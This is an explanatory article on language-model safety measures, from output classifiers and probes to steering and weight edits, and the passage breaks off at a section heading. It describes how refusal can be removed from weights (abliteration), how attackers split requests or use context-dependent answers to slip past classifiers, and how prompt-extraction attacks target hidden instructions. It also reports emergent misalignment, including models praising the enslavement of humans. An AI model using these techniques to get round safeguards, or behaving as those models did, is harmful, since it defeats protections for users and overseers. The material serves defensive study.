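# Method-agnostic and training-specific safety measures for language models

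## What safety measures act on and what they need to know

A safety measure for a language model is any step that makes harmful output less likely or helps someone find out how likely it is. Some measures are method-agnostic, meaning that people apply them in the same way however the model was trained. A simple example is a filter that checks each answer before it reaches the user. Other measures are training-specific. They rely on knowing how the developers made the model, such as which data they used, or they take effect during training. The distinction is blurry in practice, and which measures a person can use depends largely on what they have access to.

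Suppose a company receives a language model from a contractor. The contractor started from an open-weight model, whose parameters (weights) anyone may download and change, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to handle customer questions. In testing, the model answers harmful requests, such as requests for working malware, and nobody at the company knows why. The contractor may have trained it on harmful answers by mistake, or may have started from a copy that a third party had already trained to stop refusing. The training data may also have contained nothing harmful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes new experiments, found that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples can make instruction-tuned models less safe. Deliberate tampering is also common. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions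 numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

The company will look first at the model's documentation, and it will often find little there. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models have a model card, a page that describes the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the quality and structure of these cards vary widely. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models in August 2025. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Datasets are named more often for models that people download more. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*,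 found declared datasets for about 39% of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. But a dataset's name doesn't show what objective the developers used, in what order the training stages came, or whether anyone edited the weights afterwards.

### The training stages

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, discusses a well-known explanation of why pretraining is not enough: predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

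In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, state the objective for the case where the examples are harmful, but the formula is the same for any examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{\star})}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^{\star}_t \mid x,\, y^{\star}_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^{\star}$ is the example response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each next token. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which makes the exact words of the example more probable.

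In preference training, people or another model judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training shifts the model towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict these judgements, then use its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate model.

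Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs prompts but no example responses. The model generates its own, an automatic procedure gives each a score $R(x,y)$, and training raises the expected score:

$$J_{\mathrm{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

In the variant that Kabir and Tiganj used, the model produces a group of responses to each prompt. Training subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces the responses with positive results. Developers usually reward things like a correct mathematical answer or code that passes its tests, but the same formula can reinforce harmful responses. Kabir and Tiganj had a judge model reward violations of a safety policy.

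LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to apply an update, not another training objective, so developers can combine it with any of the fine-tuning methods above. They freeze a weight matrix $W$ and learn a small correction $BA$, so that the model uses $W + BA$. $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension, the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. People often share these corrections as separate files, which makes it easier to find out later exactly what the fine-tuning changed.

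### Activations, directions and weights

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations, and its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes them. The weights change only when somebody trains or edits the model, while the model computes new activations for every text.

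A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, so one can speak of directions in that space, and researchers have found that some directions correspond to recognisable features of the model's behaviour. The usual way to find one is by contrast. To obtain the refusal direction, Kabir and Tiganj ran a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through a model, recorded the activations $h_\ell(x)$ at a layer $\ell$, and subtracted one average from the other:

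$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h_\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h_\ell(x)], \qquad r_\ell = \frac{d_\ell}{\lVert d_\ell \rVert}$$

The unit vector $r_\ell$ has several uses. The product $r_\ell^{\top}h$ measures how far a given activation lies along the direction, and adding a multiple of $r_\ell$ to the activation pushes it further along. One can also alter the weights, replacing a matrix $W$ with

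$$W' = (I - r_\ell r_\ell^{\top})\,W$$

which removes whatever $W$ would have written along $r_\ell$ and leaves the rest alone. Li and colleagues recount the finding that gave this edit its notoriety: removing the one direction disables refusal completely, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless instructions. The edit, which practitioners call abliteration, takes no training at all. Later work suggests that refusal may occupy several independent directions, so "the" refusal direction is best read as a useful approximation.

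### Five levels of knowledge

A safety measure can act in four places: on the text that goes in and out, on the activations, on the weights, or on the training process. How much its user must know is a separate matter, and for that five levels are useful:

1. only the text going in and out;
2. the current weights, from which one can also compute activations;
3. a reference checkpoint, meaning an earlier or related version of the model to compare against;
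4. the training data and objectives;
5. control over the training itself.

| Measure | What it does | Where it acts | Least knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks or replaces harmful answers | Text | Level 1 |
| Probe | Classifies activations, for instance as harmful or harmless | Activations | Level 2 |
| Steering | Adds a vector to activations to change behaviour | Activations | Level 2 |
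| Circuit breaker | Trains the model so that its internal representations break down when it starts on harmful content | Weights | Level 2 |
| Weight projection | Keeps or removes the part of a weight matrix, or of an update to it, along chosen directions | Weights | Level 2 or 3 |
| Inoculation prompting | Requests or permits the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that it generalises less afterwards | Training process | Level 5 |

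The company with the faulty model is at level 2. It can put a filter in front of the model the same day, and with some engineering it can fit a probe. It can also install a circuit breaker, which requires only further training of the weights it already has, using harmful and harmless texts it chooses.

None of the six measures strictly needs level 4, which is mainly useful for diagnosis. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can review its logs and prompts and replay the components it controls, but only the provider, which has the training data, can test whether a poisoned fine-tuning set caused the behaviour.

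Inoculation prompting is at the training-specific end of the range because it works by changing the training prompts. It addresses emergent misalignment, a fault that surprised researchers, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, including some saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

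One of the controls in that work illustrates the idea behind inoculation. The team trained a model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes, and the model did not become similarly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalizes from the intent the examples imply on the assistant's part more than from the content of the code. A developer who controls the training prompts can change that implied intent, but the company in the example can't because it received the model after training.

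The company's model may not be broadly misaligned. In the same experiments, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not show broad misalignment, whereas models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests. A company that tests only for refusals would therefore catch its own model but probably pass one trained on insecure code.

Weight projection shows why "method-agnostic" is a matter of degree. The edit $W' = (I - r_\ell r_\ell^{\top})W$ requires the current weights and two sets of prompts, which anyone can write. Other versions project the fine-tuning update instead of the whole matrix. The update is the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, so these versions also require the earlier weights. SafeLoRA, for example, uses no training data, but it takes its safe subspace from the difference between an aligned model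 and its unaligned counterpart. Such a method does not require knowledge of the fine-tuning data or objective, but the company cannot use it without establishing which model its contractor started from. Li and colleagues list such pairs of base and instruction-tuned weights among the auxiliary resources that defenders commonly use, along with small collections of known harmful samples.

### Access and provenance

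The literature on auditing has its own scale of access, based on what an outsider may inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as some activation patterns, and white-box access extends this to the full activations, weights and architecture. Access to training data, training details and documentation is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses much the same categories.

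Sources define these access levels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies permission to fine-tune a model on one's own data as outside-the-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies it as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data and pipeline in white-box access, reasoning that the typical white-box investigator owns the model. They concede that in practice an investigator may have the weights but not the data. This is normal for open-weight models, so their definition fits those models poorly.

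The facts of how a model was made therefore deserve their own name, provenance. The company has complete white-box access but almost no provenance, while a customer who uses a well-documented model through a web interface has provenance but almost no access to the model's internals. Outside auditors of the leading developers have tended to lack both. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of January 2026, they rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic training documentation.

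Provenance also includes more than the data itself. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. When they asked the copy neutral questions in a format close to that of its training prompts, about 10% of its answers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. In related tests with harmless traits, such as a preference for owls, the trait was generally transmitted only when the two models had the same base model or closely matched ones. An investigator with every weight and the entire dataset would find only numbers in the data. They would also need to know which model generated the numbers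 and what base it shared with the model under investigation, which the data does not record.

### What "method-agnostic" can mean

The term "method-agnostic" is confusing because people use it to answer different questions. The easiest is whether a procedure runs on any model. The refusal-direction formulas run on any model whose activations you can read and whose weights you can edit, because they make no reference to training history.

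The evidence so far suggests that a procedure may not work equally well on every model. Li and colleagues tested representative defences under uniform conditions and found that the results depended jointly on the model's architecture and its prior alignment. Defences for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Kabir and Tiganj used three different methods to make models about equally harmful, and found that the same kind of repair had very different effects on them.

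A company does not necessarily need to know a model's training history to choose the right safety measure. If a repair works on some models and fails on others, the company can try it and measure the outcome. To show that knowing the history improves the result, one would have to compare an informed choice with an uninformed one on the same model, and allow trials for the uninformed choice. Mistaken knowledge can also do harm. Li and colleagues warn that a defence may fail or even backfire when the defender's samples of harmful behaviour do not match what the attacker implanted.

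Provenance records are most useful where the company's own tests would miss the fault. When Betley and colleagues put their test questions in a Python template, similar in form to the training examples, every model they had trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including models that had shown no emergent misalignment under the ordinary wording. A record showing that the training data consisted of code would give testers an obvious reason to try that format, which they would otherwise have to think of unprompted.

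## Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model

A company can start filtering a faulty model's inputs and outputs before it knows what went wrong. The usual filter is a classifier, a second and often smaller model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer. The best-documented example is from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic built its filter mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

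### Building and running the filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of written rules, called a constitution, that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The allowed list is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

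The team then used the rules to generate training data. They had a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, write requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. They discarded any accidental refusals. To vary the examples, they translated them, paraphrased them and inserted them into known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless text so that the classifier would learn what ordinary use looks like.

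The team fine-tuned two classifiers on these labelled examples. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier estimates, after each token the guarded model generates, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training compares each estimate with the label for the whole answer, which rewards the classifier for recognising harm early.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

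A prompt that passes the input classifier goes to the model, and the answer streams to the user until it ends or its score crosses the threshold. The system cannot take back what the user has already read. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak outputs, the filter stopped too late in 1.17% of cases. During the team's first large test, an implementation error also let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had defeated the filter completely.

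### From two classifiers to one

That first test was a bug bounty, in which Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

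*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that later testing exposed in this design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others got the model to answer in terms that were clear only to someone who had seen the prompt, so the output classifier, which scored the answer alone, missed them. Both kinds of attack tended to make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find methods that degrade the model's answers less.

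The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt. It needed no special training. They ran the existing input classifier over the whole exchange as the answer grew.

To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them. Each participant received eight questions about weapons and tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them, for a top bounty of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. A language model graded the answers against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate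 for the exchange classifier was less than half that for the older system.

These counts are very small. If the exchange classifier had been as vulnerable as the older system, testers would have found about four such attacks on average in 226,000 queries, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The evidence is somewhat stronger if we include the two later designs described below, which also score whole exchanges. Together, the three designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. But Anthropic also changed other things between campaigns, including four of the eight questions, the bounties and the model behind the filter.

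### The cascade and the probe

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks everything and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags. Since a flag at the first stage leads to a second check and not to a refusal, many false alarms are acceptable at that stage. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from a more efficient second-stage classifier, which alone cut compute by a factor of three.

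The next version replaced the first stage with a probe. As the guarded model generates an answer, it computes activations for each token anyway, and a probe merely takes a weighted sum of them:

$$z_t = w^{\top} h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

$h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, joined from all the model's layers, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled exchanges. The score $z_t$ can be any number, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into an estimated probability $p_t$ that the exchange is harmful. This takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

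A score based on one token is erratic, so the team averaged it over a window of the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one odd word scores +8, that word alone would give a probability above 99.9% and stop a harmless answer. The average over the window is −3.25, or about 4%. If all sixteen tokens score +2, the average is +2, or 88%, so a moderate but steady signal raises the probability more than one spike does. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually lose influence, because this requires storing only one number.

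Training raises another difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start innocently. If two exchanges share the same opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% on that opening. The team therefore weighted each token's contribution to the loss by

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

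where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless count for almost nothing, so it can rate an innocent opening as innocent even when the exchange ends badly. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and so a large penalty. This suits a filter that stops an answer at the first alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Averaging the two scores worked better than either alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for this average on the same data they used to test it, which may slightly overstate the result, although equal weights did almost as well.

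In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku-based classifier. For those, the deciding score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. No one found a universal jailbreak.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Running cost of filter (older system = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
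|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

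### False alarms in a million exchanges

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, compared with the 0.38% Sharma and colleagues had reported. In a million queries, that is 500 flags instead of 3,800. The probe would send about 55,000 of those queries to the second classifier, which would clear nearly all of them without users noticing.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop in refusals, which overstates what the new design achieved. The 0.38% is based on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the filter that produced them used different rules and thresholds. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that, but more than either of the two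 intermediate designs.

Even if a filter flags only 500 of a million exchanges, most of those flags can be mistakes, because very few people ask for help with weapons. If ten of the million exchanges were harmful and the filter caught all ten, the other 490 flags would be false alarms. A company should therefore be wary of treating a flag as evidence against a customer.

False alarms are also more common on some topics than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A service for chemists could have a much higher false-alarm rate than average, so a company should measure the rate on its own users' requests.

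### Deployment in 2026

Anthropic's later models show how much the choice of threshold matters. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with deliberately cautious filters, which triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, since a session can contain many queries and the filters cover more subjects, including cybersecurity. When a filter triggers, a less capable model usually answers instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

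Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrower failure that came within days. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters, and in one case write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

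For biology, the company instead loosened its filter, which had blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Both changes took weeks and involved retraining only the classifier, a considerable advantage over repairing the model itself.

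How well filters resist attack is less settled. *Constitutional Classifiers++* relied mainly on human attackers to test its filters, and treated the damage that attacks did to the model's answers as somewhat reassuring. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one attack got 92–100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed filters of three Claude models, while reducing the models' capability by less than 5%. Operators should therefore not assume that a successful attack will produce poor answers.

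### What the filter needs to know about the model

A text classifier takes only the prompt and the answer as input and doesn't use the guarded model's weights or history. The company can therefore use the same classifier whether its contractor trained the model by SFT or RLVR, and whether the harmful behaviour came from bad data or from tampering. Sharma and colleagues note that their classifiers require no change to how developers fine-tune the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues relied on this independence when they compared the older system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the exchange classifier, which guarded Claude Opus 4. They argued that the difference between the guarded models mattered little because the classifier mostly determines how robust the whole system is.

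Sharma and colleagues report a result that is encouraging for a company whose model has lost its refusals, because those refusals contributed little against skilled attackers. On a sample of prompts from the first bounty, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and about 14% against one with safety training. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. But a safety-trained model refuses many plain harmful requests itself, and without those refusals the filter has to catch them all.

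A probe depends much more on the particular model. Its learned weights $w$ apply to specific positions in the list of activations, and what the numbers at those positions represent depends on training. In a model of a different size, the list has a different length and the probe will not run. After further fine-tuning, the probe will still run, but its scores may no longer mean what they did, and the operator will get no warning. Anthropic's final system guards Sonnet 4.5 and uses a probe on that model's activations, whereas the earlier experiments used a probe on Sonnet 4.

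The company should therefore refit the probe and set its threshold again whenever the contractor delivers a new version. This takes little work because the labelled exchanges remain usable and only the activations need recomputing. Cunningham and colleagues found that a quarter of their training data was enough. The company needs the current weights for this, but it does not need to know what the contractor changed. With the weights, it could also try steering.

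### Guarding a known string

Some filters look for something much simpler than harm, such as a leaked secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into the hidden instructions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a language model to try to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and built on whatever had partly worked. Telling the model to keep the secrets, marking user input as untrusted, ranking the developer's instructions above the user's and screening incoming prompts all failed within 300 rounds.

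The defence that worked was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any answer containing a piece of the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe (three with this filter alone and three with all the defences combined) would total 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though never a complete secret.

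Checking an answer for specific forbidden strings is easier than judging whether it is harmful, because the operator knows exactly what must not get out. The code compares the answer with a short list of strings, and no argument in the prompt can change the result. There is no such list for harmful content, because people can word the same dangerous instructions in countless ways, and the same paragraph about a toxin may be fine in one conversation and dangerous in another.

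The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tested for leaks by searching for the exact text of the secrets and of passages from the hidden instructions, which is essentially what the filter had already blocked. An answer that revealed a secret in reworded or encoded form would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a check on meaning, which would bring back the uncertainty of a classifier. They also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions altogether, which is the better solution for a company handling passwords or access tokens.

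### What a filter leaves in place

Someone must define a harm before a classifier can learn to detect it, which is often difficult. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system to find its weaknesses, is high-risk dual use. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the text may not reveal either. Fable 5's filter therefore blocks such work for everyone.

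Anything outside a filter's definition gets through unless another filter covers it. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover scams that involve no malware. Knowing how a model was trained can help a company decide which rules to write. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can lead it to write such code and to praise the enslavement of humans. A filter for weapons questions would catch neither. If the company knew that its contractor had trained the model on insecure code, it could add rules for both. Otherwise, it would have to find the problems by testing.

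Filtering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model is still as likely to comply with a harmful request that the filter misses. A developer can therefore offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

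A company that runs the model on its own servers can make every request pass through the filter. Once it gives the weights to a customer, or someone steals them, the new holder can run the model without the filter. Doing so takes no training or technical skill, because the filter is a separate program. Any protection that has to stay with an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights.

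## Reading and steering a model's internal activations

The company that received the faulty model has its weights, so it can also work with the model's activations, the values it computes between the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's probe only reads activations. Steering changes them while the model runs, without changing the weights. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) brought reading and steering together under that name.

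### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The procedure starts with two sets of prompts that differ mainly in the feature of interest. Zou and colleagues usually needed 5 to 128 examples and looked for the direction along which the activations of paired examples differed most. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the simpler difference of averages $d_\ell$ given earlier. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open-weight chat models and computed this difference at every layer and each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer.

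A model with 32 layers and five such positions yields 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tried every candidate on further prompts and kept the one that best turned refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, while changing little else. Dividing this vector by its length gives the refusal direction $r$, and $r^{\top}h$ is again an activation's score along it. Steering changes the activation in one of two ways:

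$$\text{add: } h' = h + \alpha r \qquad \text{remove: } h' = h - (r^{\top}h)\,r$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. A negative strength pushes away from refusal.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Harmful prompts average $(5, 2)$ and harmless ones average $(2, -2)$, so the difference is $(3, 4)$. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful average scores 4.6 along $r$ and the harmless average scores −0.4. A new prompt with activations $(1, 0)$ scores 0.6, which is closer to the harmless average. Adding $r$ at strength 5 moves the activations to $(4, 4)$ and raises the score to 5.6, above the harmful average, so the model may well refuse. Removing $r$ from the original activations instead leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$, which scores zero. Neither change affects the part of the activations at right angles to $r$.

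Arditi and colleagues added the vector at one layer and removed it at all of them. With the vector added, one of Google's Gemma models declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The procedure found a working direction in all 13 models, some of which had been aligned with preference training and others with fine-tuning alone. With the direction removed from its weights, Alibaba's Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of test requests. After the same change, Meta's Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to only 23% with its default instructions, but to 80% without them.

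Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how the added vector takes effect. Attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens, determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. When they froze the choice of tokens, steering lost only about 9% of its performance, so it works mainly through what attention copies. They could also set 85–96% of the vector's entries to zero and keep most of the effect.

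Refusal may be an unusually easy behaviour to steer. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extracted vectors with trained ones for nine other behaviours, including writing in French and talking like a pirate, on 18 models. The trained vectors scored 0.68 on average and the best extracted ones 0.17. The extracted vectors came close only for bullet points. A company that wants to steer another behaviour may find that subtracting two averages is not enough.

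### What the refusal direction represents

Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions by gradient descent instead of computing them from averages. Training favoured directions that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, and penalised changes to its answers to harmless requests. The trained directions had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 before any change, 52.8 with the mean-difference direction removed and 56.7 with the trained one removed.

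The team then looked for whole regions of working directions. Given basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, they considered every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

They found such regions, called cones, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew. Two directions at right angles can still interact, because later layers mix them. The team therefore also looked for directions that could be removed without changing how the model used the others, and found several. Removing four or more of these from Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal more often than removing the mean-difference direction.

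In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts covering different reasons for refusing, such as hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and requests for things a model cannot do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle, but adding any of them had almost the same effect. Increasing the strength made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they worded the refusal. When the researchers removed the direction for unsafe requests, the models largely stopped refusing those but still refused roughly 30–50% of the vague or impossible ones, so no single direction accounts for all refusals.

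A mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts also mixes whether a request is harmful with whether the model will refuse it, which a defender may want to separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected cases where refusal did not match harmfulness, such as harmful requests that a model had accepted. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these accepted harmful requests were similar to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few tokens later, they were similar to those for other accepted requests. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes a similar split across layers, with the two signals entangled in early layers and separate in deeper ones.

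Zhao and colleagues tested whether the difference mattered by adding a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In the comments on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team confirmed that "refusal" in this test meant answering "No" and suggested that the refusal direction may simply promote words of refusal. If so, it would produce "No" whatever the model had computed about harm, which would make that half of the test weak evidence. The harmfulness result is more convincing because that direction pushed the answer away from a refusal word.

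The distinction is useful to a company whose model has stopped refusing harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged, so a probe at the right token could still detect those requests. On harmful prompts that use persuasion, their detector reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to link the two directions.

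### Borrowing a vector from a related model

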